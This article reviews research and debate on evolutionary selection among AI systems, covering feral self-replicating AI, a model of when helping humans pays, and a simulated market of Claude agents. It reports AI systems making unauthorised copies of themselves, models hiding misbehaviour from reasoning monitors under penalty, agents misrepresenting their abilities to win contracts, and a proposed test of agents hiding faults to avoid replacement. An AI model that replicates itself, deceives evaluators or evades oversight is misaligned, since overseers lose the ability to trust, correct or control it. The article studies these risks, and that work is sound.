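The cleaning removes nearly every copy, but the survivors are the hardest to remove, and they can then multiply. Müller and colleagues compare this to how antibiotics promote resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he argues that feral AI systems would face capable opponents, including domesticated AI.

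A reader of his essay added that feral dogs, because they descend from animals that people bred, remain friendlier to people than wolves. By analogy, an escaped AI system might keep much of its training. How long that lasted would depend on whether friendliness helped its copies spread.

### The reply in PNAS

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that the danger was further away than the three scientists had suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters.

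A calculation supports them on this. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, it will pass 1,000 independent tests without a failure about 90% of the time:

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

If a system fails once in every 10,000 uses, a million uses would produce about 100 failures. This is a reason to distrust a clean test record, though rare failures are not necessarily self-serving.

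Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They argue that this ability removes an obstacle to an ecosystem scenario, though they don't attribute it to evolution. For that scenario to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, and keep obtaining computing power without help.

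Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger becomes obvious.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule. He supports the three scientists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so their disagreement over precaution matters less in practice than its tone suggests.

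He disagrees with them more sharply about deception. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth that looks like something else survives to leave offspring, and the genes for its disguise spread. Boudry argues that nothing similar happens to a language model, because deceiving people does not affect whether it is copied. He thinks models only imitate the deceptive people in their training text, and that developers retrain them when they notice the deception.

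If a model scores better on its developers' tests by appearing honest than by being honest, its future copies depend on successful deception. This isn't true of a lie that gains the model nothing. Even when deception helps, the effect may be small, and developers who catch the model will select against it. Whether selection favors deception overall therefore depends on how often developers catch it, which neither side of the debate has measured.

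In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to use in governance. They ask for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication.

### When does helping humans pay?

Selection among AI systems would depend partly on how accurately people reward the systems that help them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model to find out when selection would favour helpful systems. The model has two kinds of AI: aligned systems, which spend some of their resources on helping humans, and self-directed systems, which spend all of their resources on copying themselves.

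Competition favours AI systems that help humans only if helping gives them an advantage their rivals do not get. AI's dependence on humans is not enough to ensure this. If aligned systems make people richer, and people then build more data centres for every kind of AI, self-directed systems share the benefit without having contributed to it.

In the model, this advantage comes from shared failures. Copies of one AI system have the same weights and often run in the same data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. If humans prefer to restore copies that have helped them, a line of AI systems that includes some aligned copies recovers better after a failure, though it grows more slowly in normal times.

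Some invented numbers show how this works. In a normal generation, each self-directed copy leaves 3 copies and each aligned copy leaves 2. One generation in five brings a failure that disables the whole line. Humans then judge each copy, and they judge correctly with probability $s$. They restore the copies they consider aligned and abandon the others. If a fraction $f$ of the line is aligned, its average growth per generation in the long run is

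$$(3-f)^{0.8}\,\big[(1-s) + (2s-1)f\big]^{0.2}$$

The first factor covers normal generations and the second covers failures. An aligned copy has a probability $s$ of being restored, and a self-directed copy has a probability $1-s$. The gap between them is

$$r = s-(1-s) = 2s-1$$

The table gives the aligned share at which the line grows fastest.

| Accuracy $s$ | $r$ | Aligned share with the fastest growth |
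|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

When people judge perfectly, a line with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure. A line with 60% aligned copies grows about 1.82-fold per generation, compared with 1.74-fold for a fully aligned line, so selection favours a mixture. When people's accuracy is 50%, they are guessing, so an aligned copy loses by helping and gets nothing in return. With these numbers, the aligned share already reaches zero when accuracy falls to 70%.

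Lo and Zhao compare the accuracy of human targeting with relatedness in biology. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping others spreads if

$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is how closely the two are related. Relatedness matters because it makes the benefit likely to reach other carriers of the gene. Accurate targeting similarly makes human support likely to reach aligned systems rather than their rivals.

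Even if people judge perfectly, alignment can disappear when AI systems can recover without humans. In the example, this happens once about 43% of the self-directed copies can repair themselves. Lo and Zhao derive similar limits for their own model. In their model, selection favours no alignment if accuracy is below a minimum, or if autonomy is above a maximum, even when people judge perfectly.

Both conditions may weaken over time. AI systems that invest in repairing themselves depend less on people. Even without such investment, a growing AI population can exceed people's capacity to restore it. If people can restore 1,000 copies after a failure, they can restore all of a population of 1,000, but only a tenth of a population of 10,000. Checking which systems are aligned also takes effort, and people benefit whether or not they do the checking, so each person would prefer to leave it to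 others.

Alignment may survive selection but still be too weak to protect people. In the model, aligned activity helps the human population grow, self-directed activity harms it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. Selection can therefore maintain some helpful behaviour while the human population declines. When AI cannot restore itself, this decline is self-limiting, because fewer humans means less support for AI and therefore less harm. When AI can grow independently, the model does not guarantee human survival.

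Stricter control does not always help. If evaluators make mistakes, a severe penalty can make appearing aligned or evading control more rewarding than being aligned. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao's model also predicts that alignment that depends on restrictions will gradually erode after people lift them, unless people keep rewarding it. If so, the friendliness of feral dogs offers little reassurance, because it would last only as long as it did not put them at a disadvantage.

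The most important assumption behind these results is that helping humans leaves an AI system with fewer copies of itself. At present the reverse is usually true, because people pay to run systems that help them. The model is better suited to a future in which AI systems can obtain computing power in other ways. It also has no measured value for the accuracy of human judgement. Still, it shows how two of the earlier positions could be correct under different conditions. Selection can favour helpfulness when people judge accurately and AI needs them, as Boudry and Friederich expect, but it can favour the self-directed systems that Hendrycks fears when either condition fails.

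### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents underwent selection. Twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems in a simulated market. They all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

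Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, the small piece of text that a language model writes at each step. The researchers replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. To create the replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

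The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy, received no feedback, and kept no memory of earlier rounds. The program that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either. So no agent could plan to do well in the market, and any adaptation had to come from which prompts the researchers' procedure removed and which it copied.

A third version had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. This neutral condition shows what happens when prompts vary and are inherited, but success doesn't affect which agents survive or are copied. The researchers ran each condition ten times, and the table shows the results.

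| Condition | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens in first round | Tokens in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection was strong because of the payment rules. In the market with fines, an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units per round on average and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the other market, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round, so it also goes bankrupt in about five rounds.

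Where errors were heavily penalized, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and "double-check your calculations". Where token use was heavily penalized, they included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A model that multiplies five-digit numbers without writing out its working usually gets them wrong. That market didn't penalize accuracy itself, but accuracy collapsed because selection for short answers removed the working that made answers correct.

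Average accuracy and average token use were what biologists call correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, their correlation was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets. The correlation therefore came from the way the model does arithmetic, and selection on one trait also changed the other.

### How much of the change was selection?

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.117$), but with ten runs they could easily have missed a real effect. Token use rose too. They say they cannot rule out the possibility that Claude tends to add instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt, and that longer instructions encourage more careful work.

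If the drift is real, the change from the first round to the last is a poor measure of selection. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. In the market with a charge for tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Selection may therefore have lowered accuracy in the second market more than it raised it in the first. Both final differences in accuracy from the neutral condition were statistically significant, and the lower token use in the second market was too. The higher token use in the first market was not significant, and the researchers do not attribute it to selection.

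The lines of descent are consistent with this. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of about seven founders still had descendants at the end.

### Selfish results without selfish drives

Pilgrim and colleagues observe that the behaviour of an agent that costs little to run and gives useless answers resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes. It fits his definition because the agent's prompt spreads at the expense of anyone who relies on the answers. Nobody, including the agent, intended this, so the result supports his claim that selection can work without an agent's intent. It also shows that selection needs little to produce such behaviour, at least when researchers do the copying.

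The experiment does not show that competition gives AI systems self-serving drives. The only thing a silent calculator does that helps it stay in business is write very little. At 10% accuracy, it would lose 350 units per round in the market with fines and go bankrupt in about three rounds. The agents also could not communicate, trade, protect their balances or influence who was copied. They therefore had no way to act on a wish to survive, and the experiment could not have detected one.

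In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this was domestication, because people set the rules and controlled reproduction. But if these breeders had wanted cheap and correct answers, they would have got cheap and wrong ones. Customers who checked the answers would presumably have stopped paying for them, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in many real uses people cannot check, or don't. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that writing out the working improves accuracy. With less familiar pairs of traits, a side effect could be much harder to foresee. They used only one model and one simple task, and they suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens as a next step.

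Other experiments show behaviour that is closer to self-serving, but they resemble natural selection less. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Because each agent changed its own strategy, the deception could have come from reasoning about how to win, without any selection among agents.

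In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a giving game over ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Competition did not make all the agents more selfish, and the results seem to have depended heavily on the underlying model. But the study had no neutral condition for comparison, so some of the change may have come from how each model rewrote its strategies rather than from competition.

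Researchers could test Hendrycks's prediction about drives by combining features of these experiments. They would give agents some way to keep themselves running at their users' expense, such as hiding faults that would lead to their replacement. The researchers would copy successful agents in one group and randomly chosen agents in another, without telling either group what success meant. If hiding faults became more common only in the first group, selection would have caused it. The researchers could then move the surviving agents to a setting where replacement no longer depended on faults. Agents that kept hiding faults there would have at least a persistent habit. To show a drive to survive, they would also have to find new ways to avoid replacement.
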